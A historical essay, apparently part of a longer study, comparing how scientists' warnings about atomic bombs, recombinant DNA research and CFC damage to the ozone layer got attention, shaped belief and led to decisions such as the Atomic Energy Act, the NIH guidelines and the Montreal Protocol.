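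The warning could still have changed officials' minds, but other scientists gave them contrary advice. Compton, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer formed the Interim Committee's scientific panel. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed about the bomb, but wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The Interim Committee accepted their view on 21 June.

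Szilard then appealed to the president. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard's first version had opposed any use at all, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The petition went through the Manhattan Project's chain of command, and neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. The National Archives hold two later lists that divide the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks officials drew up the lists to retaliate.

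The petition might have changed little even if it had reached Truman. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, 2025) describes the historian Alex Wellerstein's argument that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb. As commander-in-chief, though, Truman could have stopped the attack.

### Going public

After the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, scientists could talk openly about the bomb, and the public wanted to hear from them. Members of Franck's circle founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that September. Its editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, had drafted most of the Franck Report. In October he and the physicist John Simpson wrote in *Life* that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public. Groups at the laboratories formed a national federation in November, and by 1948 it had nearly 2,500 members, according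 to the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*.

In March 1946 the federation published *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilard, Niels Bohr and others. In one essay, the physicist Philip Morrison described what an atomic bomb would do to New York. Katharine Way, who had signed Szilard's petition, co-edited the book. Later that year Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the campaign.

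The public first saw the Franck Report in May 1946, when the *Bulletin* printed a censored version. Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that the censors had removed some passages with no technical content. One crossed-out sentence appears to say that other nations might come to regard the United States as "a nascent Germany". Rabinowitch had asked for the report's release as part of a campaign over a bill in Congress. An officer who handled the request believed the scientists wanted to show that they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell.

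The movement had broad but not unanimous support among the scientists. *Federation of American Scientists*, an encyclopedia entry, says that roughly 90% of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the federation's mission, although Lawrence discouraged colleagues from joining such groups. It puts the wider movement at about 3,000 people. It also quotes Alice Kimball Smith's 1965 history, which describes the scientists as trying to direct political and social change "toward a particular end". They pursued both civilian control of atomic energy at home and international control.

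### A law at home

Congress had to decide who would take over the Manhattan Project after the war. In October 1945, Truman urged it to quickly pass the May-Johnson bill, which the Interim Committee had drafted. The bill would have put all atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified for it. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, says that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence considered the bill acceptable, while many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge complained about it.

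The dissenters travelled to Washington, lobbied legislators and reporters, and got the House committee to reopen its hearings. Truman's support for the bill weakened that autumn. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to civilians, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

The Federation of American Scientists says it was instrumental in the act's passage. Its account of its own success deserves some suspicion, but the order of events supports it. In early October the May-Johnson bill had the backing of the president, the army and the country's best-known physicists, and within weeks of the protests it had stalled. The scientists were also helped by some of Truman's own staff, who disliked the bill because it gave the president too little control over the commission, and by a dispute among senators over which committee should handle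 the subject. Without the protests, these officials would have had less time and less reason to act, so the scientists probably did change the outcome.

The scientists got less than they had asked for. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the Senate was working on the bill. The final act gave the military a formal liaison committee and allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States. Scientists had fought the May-Johnson bill partly because of its secrecy rules, but the law that passed had stricter ones.

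### No agreement abroad

The campaign for international control also produced a detailed proposal, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), written mostly by a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer. It is usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after the two officials in charge. Franck and colleagues had suggested rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* went further and gave an international agency direct control of all dangerous activities, from mines to reactors, while leaving other research to nations and private groups. The consultants acknowledged that sharing knowledge in this way would probably shorten the American monopoly, which they expected to end anyway.

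Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first, then discussing controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

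The campaigns for civilian control and international control of atomic energy had the same experts, the same arguments and much the same publicity. To win civilian control, the campaigners needed to persuade a few hundred politicians in Washington, where everyone agreed that Congress had to pass some law and a rival bill was soon available. International control also required the agreement of Stalin, who had his own bomb programme and no reason to worry about American public opinion, so a more persuasive campaign in the United States could hardly have won him over.

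The scientists may not even have put international control on the government's agenda. The Department of Energy's account shows that the Interim Committee discussed international inspection on 31 May 1945, before Franck and colleagues wrote their report.

The historian Paul Boyer went further in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), arguing that the scientists' frightening descriptions of atomic war backfired by making Americans more receptive to calls for nuclear superiority. The polls can't settle this, but they show that the wish to keep the bomb predated those descriptions. In September 1945, 73% of Americans wanted to keep the secret of making it rather than hand it to the UN Security Council, and 71% did in October.

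### What Americans took in

In another October 1945 poll in Jackson's collection, only 2% named controlling the atomic bomb as the most important problem for the coming year, compared with 42% for jobs and 32% for strikes. That December, 83% saw a very real danger that atomic bombs would kill most of the world's city dwellers in another world war. Within four months of Hiroshima, most people believed another war could be catastrophic, though few had ranked controlling the bomb as the most important problem.

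The best evidence on what the scientists' campaign achieved comes from surveys that the Social Science Research Council planned for the summer of 1946. Interviewers questioned people in June and August, before and after two widely publicised atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Sylvia Eberhart (1947) gave the main findings in the *Bulletin*, and she and Leonard Cottrell later published the full results as *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age*.

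By August, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, and nearly all thought it was extremely destructive. The tests did not change this, though many people were surprised that the bombs had not sunk more ships. Half said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Most of the people who weren't worried accepted that it was dangerous. Only one in seven of them said they were calm because it posed no threat to the country, and only about 1% of people said anyone had exaggerated the danger. Those who weren't worried usually said that they could do nothing about the bomb, that they had their own affairs to attend to, or that it was a job for scientists and the government. Eberhart quotes one person who knew that the bomb could destroy whole cities but said, "I let the government worry about it."

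The scientists' two most repeated claims were that other countries would soon have the bomb and that there was no defence against it. Many people accepted the first. About a quarter had no opinion on how long other countries would need, but most of the rest thought it would not be long, and only 2% said other countries would never manage it. Far fewer people accepted the second claim. A quarter agreed that there was no defence, while well over a third expected the United States to develop one before any other country had the bomb. Eberhart thought the press had probably treated the two questions differently. She also found "immense faith" in American science, and people reasoned that scientists who could invent the bomb could invent a defence too. The scientists' prestige may therefore have made it easier to dismiss their warning that there was no defence.

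Even the claim that people accepted, that other countries could build a bomb fairly soon, had little effect on what they wanted. Most of those who opposed giving the UN control of the bomb had just told the interviewer that they believed this claim. A third of all respondents could not say what the UN was for, and many took "control" to mean giving the secret away to foreigners. Eberhart concluded that repeating the facts would not necessarily make people more concerned, which is a problem for the deficit model.

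Distrust of the Soviet Union grew during the same period. Old Magazine Articles quotes William Lydgate, the editor of the Gallup Poll, as writing that within a year of Japan's defeat almost nobody expected Russia to co-operate. People who held that view had a reason to oppose sharing control of the bomb, however frightened they were of it.

### Castle Bravo and the test ban

Eberhart expected people's calm to end quickly if a threatening incident involved the bomb. The nearest thing to such an incident was Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States carried out at Bikini on 1 March 1954. The explosion had the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, two and a half times what the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive debris, or fallout, landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members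 fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Inspectors found contaminated tuna in Japanese markets, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

This was a focusing event even though it had far fewer victims than Hiroshima, where the bomb had killed tens of thousands. Most Americans thought of Hiroshima as the end of a war, whereas fallout from tests came down in peacetime on countries that had nothing to do with them. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones. In 1946 people had told interviewers that the bomb was too remote to worry about, which was harder to say after Bravo.

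The earlier warnings had not prepared people for this danger. The Franck Report was about an arms race and attacks on cities, and the protesters of the 1950s were worried about their food as well as war. But the earlier campaign had produced experienced people and a place for them to publish. The US Atomic Energy Commission did not publish a substantial account of Bravo's fallout until February 1955. By then Ralph Lapp, who had signed Szilard's petition ten years before, was already explaining the hazard in the *Bulletin*, and he later wrote a book about the *Lucky Dragon*. In January 1958 Linus Pauling, a chemist who had served on Einstein's Emergency Committee, gave the UN a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

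They also asked for something easier to grant. A test in the atmosphere can be detected from far away, so a ban on such tests needed no foreign inspectors on Soviet territory and no international agency to run uranium mines. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to permit.

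The Bravo test and the scientists' warnings both seem to have mattered. Bravo did far more to make testing a public issue, since eight years of warnings had not done so. But without scientists willing to contradict official statements, people would have found it hard to learn what the fallout meant. Neither fully explains the treaty, which was signed nine years after Bravo. The missile crisis gave President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a strong separate reason to want an agreement, and no one can say whether they would have reached one without the protests.

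### How far the warnings got

| Step | Secret warnings, 1945 | Public campaign, 1945–1946 | Fallout campaign, 1954–1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | A few officials and their advisers | Very wide, mainly because of Hiroshima | Worldwide, mainly because of Castle Bravo |
| Belief | The scientific panel disagreed | Most people expected other countries to get the bomb; few accepted that there was no defence | Many people came to see testing itself as a danger |
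| Priority | No visible effect | Low among the public, high for a time in Congress | High enough to sustain protests in several countries |
| Decision | None | Civilian control, probably thanks to the scientists; no international control | A partial test ban, to which the scientists contributed |
| Reduced harm | None | Hard to show | Less fallout |

The treaty's clearest benefit was less fallout. The three countries that signed it stopped testing in the atmosphere, and radioactivity in the air fell over the following years even though France and China continued. But the arms race went on, and the United States conducted more than half of its nuclear tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground.

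No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the scientists' warnings may have helped make leaders more careful. Fear of retaliation is at least as good an explanation, though Franck and colleagues had thought such fear would not be enough to keep American cities safe.

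## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1980

The biologists who warned about gene-splicing in the 1970s had more control over the danger than the atomic scientists, whose bombs belonged to governments. The biologists were planning the risky experiments themselves and could call them off.

Gene-splicing, which scientists call recombinant DNA, moves genes between species that do not normally exchange them. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) explains the method. Bacteria can carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main DNA. A biologist removes a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with similarly cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of the loops close with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologist puts one of these loops into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. The new piece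 usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, but the bacterium can multiply into a large culture, and sometimes it makes the protein that the foreign gene codes for, such as insulin.

Biologists usually did this with *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. They feared that a strain carrying genes for cancer, toxins or antibiotic resistance might infect a laboratory worker and spread. An escaped strain could not be recalled. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a companion to Grace's study of Szilard, also records less obvious fears. One scientist worried that *E. coli* able to digest cellulose would deprive people of dietary fibre and cause more bowel disease.

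Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to splice DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in animals, and put it into E. coli. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and made the first objection in a private telephone call to Berg. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment off. One colleague, David Baltimore, recalled that they thought the chance of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. Mertz gave up her project because, however small the chance, she did not want to create "a monster that killed a million people", and she said she had been thinking of the atomic bomb.

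### From a letter to a moratorium

In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to splice genes. The participants voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences and, by a smaller majority, to publish the letter. In the letter, Singer and Söll (1973), who had chaired the meeting, wrote that biologists might eventually create "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if necessary.

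The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. It advised biologists only to think carefully before splicing other animal DNA. It also called for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Berg and his ten co-signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

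The letter asked scientists to pause only some experiments, which was easier to accept than a halt to the whole field. People often remember it as a full halt, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it that way. Although nobody enforced the moratorium, Berg and Singer later wrote that everyone observed it, and Grace agrees. The signatories included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the easier technique and had as much to lose from a delay as anyone.

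### Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the start that the meeting would not cover biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people.

The meeting was heated. The organisers expected to lose a vote, so they planned not to hold one. On the last evening, lawyers explained what scientists and their institutions might owe if an experiment hurt somebody. Berg remembered some of the audience turning pale and thought the talks changed the outcome. The next day the biologist Sydney Brenner demanded a vote, and no more than five or six people voted against any part of the organisers' statement. The opponents included Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure,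 who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, which casts some doubt on the consensus.

The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended resuming most of the work with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. It sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and advised against a few altogether, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted the rules to start strict and change with experience. They also wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

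### The NIH guidelines

The new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the day after the conference. When it produced a draft that July, 48 biologists petitioned the agency, complaining that the safety standards were too low. NIH (1976) released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied at once to its own laboratories and to everyone it funded, and they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Each type of experiment required one of four levels of physical containment:

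| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows into the laboratory, so that microbes do not drift out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, airlocks, and a shower on leaving |

The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. At the first level, EK1, biologists could use K-12, a common laboratory strain of E. coli that rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 called for a version weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside. For EK3, scientists had to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

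### The alarm spreads

Berg thought that inviting journalists to Asilomar had won the public's trust, because nobody could call the meeting secret. But when scientists halt research that their own careers depend on, the halt also suggests that they know of something serious, which gives it what Kasperson and colleagues call a high signal value. Time's "Doomsday: Tinkering with Life" compared the moratorium to physicists' attempt in 1939 to keep atomic research from Germany.

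In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Singer testified that the NIH guidelines were adequate. The council nevertheless used the scientists' containment scale to decide which experiments to stop. It banned those rated P3 and P4 for three months, and later extended the ban to six.

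The council also appointed a review board, whose members included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nurse, a community worker, an engineer and a social worker. According to Talbot, none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted their report the next month, so a local law backed the guidelines in Cambridge.

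The board's conclusion fits the deficit model better than most of the evidence on AI does, because laypeople who learned the details ended up close to the experts' position. But unlike someone who reads a warning in a newspaper, they could question the experts and prohibit the work.

Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy asked President Ford in July 1976 to make sure that all researchers followed the guidelines, which did not bind private companies. A committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified. The proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a complete moratorium. One bill in each chamber got through full committee but neither reached the floor, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. Talbot blames disagreement over what the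 bills should contain. Singer and other prominent researchers had testified against the bills, and Berg thought that politicians lost interest in a ban once they saw the commercial prospects.

New York State, Maryland and towns such as Princeton and Berkeley made the guidelines compulsory, although the National Library of Medicine reports that no legal controls passed at any level.

### The rules relax

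By then many scientists thought the guidelines were too strict. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that spliced genes could not make it cause disease. NIH lowered most of the containment levels in December 1978 and exempted the experiments it considered safest. In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether.

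The 1978 revision also gave outsiders more say. The NIH committee grew to 25 voting members, and at least six had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's safety committee had to include at least two people from outside the university to represent the surrounding community.

### A harm that never came

Defenders of Asilomar say the field paused, learned what it needed to know and then went ahead safely. The National Library of Medicine credits the guidelines with avoiding potential problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. The clearest benefit was that the guidelines made many biochemists learn safer lab habits, which had little to do with gene-splicing. These biochemists had entered the field without training in microbiology, and some drew liquids into pipettes by mouth or poured bacterial cultures down the sink.

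Critics think the scientists defined the problem so that they could solve it themselves. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that Asilomar dealt with the experiments its participants wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and misuse. He also noted that the organisers invited few people from the health sciences and nobody to speak for the environment. The historian Susan Wright likewise argued that narrowing the question to laboratory safety helped prevent outside control. Part of this argument is supported by what Singer wrote in 1976, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", because she thought laws would be too inflexible. But a scientist can oppose a law she thinks is bad and still want to prevent an epidemic, and the revised guidelines brought in some of the outsiders whom Asilomar had left out.

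The critics have a stronger point about weapons. One of the conference's working groups wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest potential hazard and called for an international ban. Grace cites evidence that Soviet scientists used gene-splicing to develop weapons. A longer agenda at Asilomar probably would not have prevented this, since the Soviet Union had already joined a treaty against biological weapons.

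A third reading is that gene-splicing was never very dangerous, so we can learn little about the warning from the good outcome. The relaxation of the rules is a rough test, because outbreaks should have followed if the precautions had been preventing them. But in 1983, after thousands of laboratories had made millions of spliced bacterial lines, Talbot still reported that nobody had demonstrated any actual hazard. The precautions were therefore not what made ordinary experiments with K-12 safe. The test is weaker for toxin genes and dangerous microbes, which remained under tighter rules.

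That doesn't make the scientists' forecast wrong. Berg told Grace that the committee members "believed the experiments probably had little or no risk", but that none of them would say the risk was zero. With a 1% chance of disaster, there would still have been no disaster 99 times out of 100, so one harmless outcome is weak evidence that the risk was zero rather than small. Better evidence came later, when scientists learned that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, which makes spliced organisms less novel. The Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis had made a similar argument to Berg in September 1974, and scientists still disagree about whether the others should have accepted it then.

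The outcome also doesn't show that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The biologist George Church and his colleagues later found that some of the weakened bacteria could survive by feeding on the contents of broken wild ones. Grace also points out that halving the number of escapes would halve the harm from a bug that causes stomach aches, but if escapes happened once a month and any one of them could destroy civilisation, halving them would only delay the disaster by about a month. A warning about a harm that never came can show whether people are able to stop and change how they work, but not that they were in danger or that stopping saved them.

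### Why the biologists could pause

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks the field's small size made a voluntary agreement easier to reach. Many leading figures had signed the letter, and a biologist who ignored it would have had to face them as colleagues. Biologists also had to give up only certain experiments, and the pause lasted only about seven months. The short duration helped, because the new technique was so simple that it would soon have been hard to keep track of everyone who used it.

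NIH paid for the vast majority of the research, so it could withdraw money from anyone who broke the guidelines. That helps explain why universities followed the rules from 1976, but not why scientists observed the moratorium two years earlier, when no such penalty existed. Pressure from colleagues and fear of regulation better explain the moratorium.

Companies had little at stake in 1974, far less than AI developers had when people later proposed moratoriums on their work. A few firms, including the insulin maker Eli Lilly, took part in the discussions at Asilomar, but none had a product to protect. Once companies entered the field, they followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Berg thought they did so more carefully than most universities. They could afford secure buildings, and their neighbours might have tried to close them down. Commercial interest was therefore compatible with safety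 rules, but if Berg is right about Congress, it made a ban less likely.

### The verdict at each step

The warning got attention first from biologists, and press coverage then helped bring it to city councils and Congress. Its effect on belief is clear only among scientists, most of whom accepted that the experiments needed precautions even if they thought harm unlikely. The hearings and bills show that some officials were worried, but they do not measure what voters believed. The issue became a priority within the field and briefly in Cambridge. Congress held months of hearings on it but did not bring it to a vote.

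The evidence is strongest for the fourth step, the decision. The 1974 letter asked for a pause, an NIH committee and an international conference, and within seven months all three had happened. NIH set up the committee that October, and there had been no accident or election since the letter that could explain the decision instead. Few warnings are so directly connected to what people did next. As for reduced harm, the pause and the guidelines probably did not prevent an epidemic, because there was probably none to prevent, but better habits may have spared some laboratory workers an infection from ordinary microbes.

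## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1988

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned about CFCs, which other people made and sold. Unlike the biologists of the 1970s, who could call off their own experiments, they had to persuade customers, companies and eventually governments.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a family of gases that do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean electronics and push hairspray out of cans. People were buying 2.3 billion CFC-powered aerosol cans a year by 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

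CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which makes them safe to handle but also means that nothing there destroys them. Molina and Rowland calculated in 1974 that they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, gives it up to a loose oxygen atom, and can then destroy more ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The two chemists estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Any damage would therefore probably get worse for some time after it was detected, even if everyone stopped using CFCs at once. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs.

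### The spray can

The finding appeared in *Nature* in June 1974 and drew little public reaction, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021). That changed later in the year, when Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hairspray. They worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and held a press conference. They said a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. People who believed them could avoid products containing CFCs the next time they shopped.

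Industry had asked what happened to these gases first. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, invited other makers to a meeting on the subject in 1972. DuPont wrote in the invitation that nearly a billion pounds of such gases escaped each year and that it was prudent to investigate their effects. Nineteen companies then set up a research programme that eventually spent at least $20 million. But after Molina and Rowland, who were outside the industry, supplied an answer, CFC manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* reportedly suggested that the two were Soviet agents.

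Many consumers believed the chemists, or at least saw no reason to take the risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), wrote that Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1975 the household products maker SC Johnson broke with the rest of the industry and dropped CFCs. Gillette later did the same, and both companies advertised against products that still contained the gases. Oregon and the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor passed bans. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, almost every American company had already switched, largely because of pressure from customers and rival firms. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands passed bans too, but most of Europe did not.

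The aerosol ban went ahead even though the press had not presented the case as settled. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2012) reports that the *Observer* announced that the aerosol scare might be over, and that Rowland found a mistake in his own calculations. When the US National Academy of Sciences published a cautious report in 1976, the *New York Times* said it recommended a curb on aerosols, while the *Washington Post*'s headline was "Aerosol Ban Opposed by Science Unit".

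The ban on CFC sprays was easy partly because other propellants were cheaper. The lower price also helped Mexico's aerosol industry lead its own switch. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners heard the same warning but had no cheap replacement. From 1976 to 1988 they denied the science and predicted dire consequences if they had to change. This comparison suggests that the cost of acting on a warning matters at least as much as how convincing the warning is.

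### The lull and the hole

Aerosols had accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, but growth in other uses soon offset the bans. Meanwhile, estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell. According to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980), NASA estimated that the world would eventually lose 15% to 18% of its ozone if emissions continued at about their mid-1970s level, and the US National Academy estimated 16.5%. By 1984 the Academy had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. The European Community had agreed only to a voluntary limit on production, which the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates to 1979.

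This looks like the later part of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which interest fades while the problem remains. But some of the people mobilised by the first alarm kept working on the problem. The United Nations Environment Programme set up a group in 1981 to draft a treaty. In the United States, a petition written by the lawyer Alan Miller compelled the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to adopt a plan for protecting the ozone layer, according to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021).

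In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and share information. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex. Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every southern spring since at least 1981. Stations run by several countries had recorded low readings for years, but nobody had recognised what they meant. Japanese scientists had published theirs in 1984 without alerting any policymaker. The scientists most involved in ozone policy were not watching Antarctica, because they had not predicted a hole there.

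Farman blamed CFCs at once, though his evidence was not enough to show that they were the cause. Newspapers then printed NASA's images of a hole over the South Pole. In September 1987 about two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

### DuPont's promise

In 1974 DuPont told Congress that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, and in 1975 it repeated this promise in newspaper advertisements. The promise left DuPont to judge whether the evidence met that condition, and for more than a decade the company said that it did not. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when stricter rules seemed unlikely and the substitutes would have cost more than CFCs.

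In 1986 DuPont supported international limits. But in early March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. The senators had reminded him of the promise. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

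DuPont kept its word, but only after selling the chemicals for another 14 years. A company may sincerely promise to stop under a certain condition and still be slow to conclude that the condition has been met. The timing in March suggests that the new measurements changed DuPont's position, since little else happened in those nine days. But the treaty had made the decision much cheaper, because it would soon restrict every large producer and create a market for replacements. In 1987 an EPA team had estimated that replacements would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them voluntarily.

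### Why governments acted

The European Environment Agency (2003) says that the discovery of the ozone hole "triggered" international action, which would make it a focusing event. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, had argued otherwise in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Nobody had yet shown what caused the hole, so the negotiators set it aside and argued over forecasts of worldwide ozone loss. He gave more credit to close work between scientists and diplomats, and to American leadership. The Open University likewise notes that governments reached agreement before any evidence linked the hole to CFCs.

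The political scientist Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubted that negotiators disregarded the ozone hole just because it was off the agenda. In her view, scientific facts alone do not lead governments to a policy. People who explained the science to officials framed it in a way that favoured precaution, and the hole made officials more willing to accept that framing. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), emphasised scientific assessments, which are formal reviews of what is known about a question. Governments had been able to choose the report they liked from rival national ones, until a large international assessment, completed around the time of the Vienna Convention, gave them all a single account that was hard to dismiss.

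These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Benedick attended the negotiations and is a good witness to which arguments the delegates used, but delegates could have been alarmed by the ozone hole without citing it. The order of events is also consistent with all three explanations. The treaty talks began before the hole was known, so it did not start them, but countries agreed to binding cuts only afterwards.

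None of these explanations accounts for why the United States pushed for deep cuts while the European Community resisted them. Both had the same assessment and had seen the same pictures of Antarctica. The earlier history of aerosol sprays probably explains some of the difference. American companies had already stopped using CFCs in aerosols, the easiest use to give up, and wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits. European companies still had the aerosol market to defend. They claimed that no alternatives existed, even though the aerosols they exported to the United States had been free of CFCs since the American ban. The consumer boycott of the 1970s may therefore have influenced the treaty by changing what American industry stood to lose.

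Regulation helped bring about the substitutes it also depended on. Once the protocol was signed, American food packers agreed to drop one of the main CFCs within a year, and the telephone company AT&T announced a cleaning fluid made from plant extracts that could replace half of another. Willi and colleagues argue that some such changes were feasible in the mid-1970s, but they do not call the delay unreasonable, because the science was still in dispute.

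Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. Marco Gonzalez, who wrote the 2018 account with Andersen, had run the treaty's secretariat. He and Andersen credit studies completed in 1975, along with related warnings, with stopping American plans for supersonic airliners, whose exhaust might have damaged the ozone layer. The studies came too late to be the cause, because Congress had stopped funding the American plane in 1971.

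### Collections of warnings that came true

The ozone layer is one of 14 cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. They asked each writer when the first credible warning came, what people did about it, and what harm or expense resulted. Most of the writers had taken part in the events, and Farman wrote the chapter on ozone.

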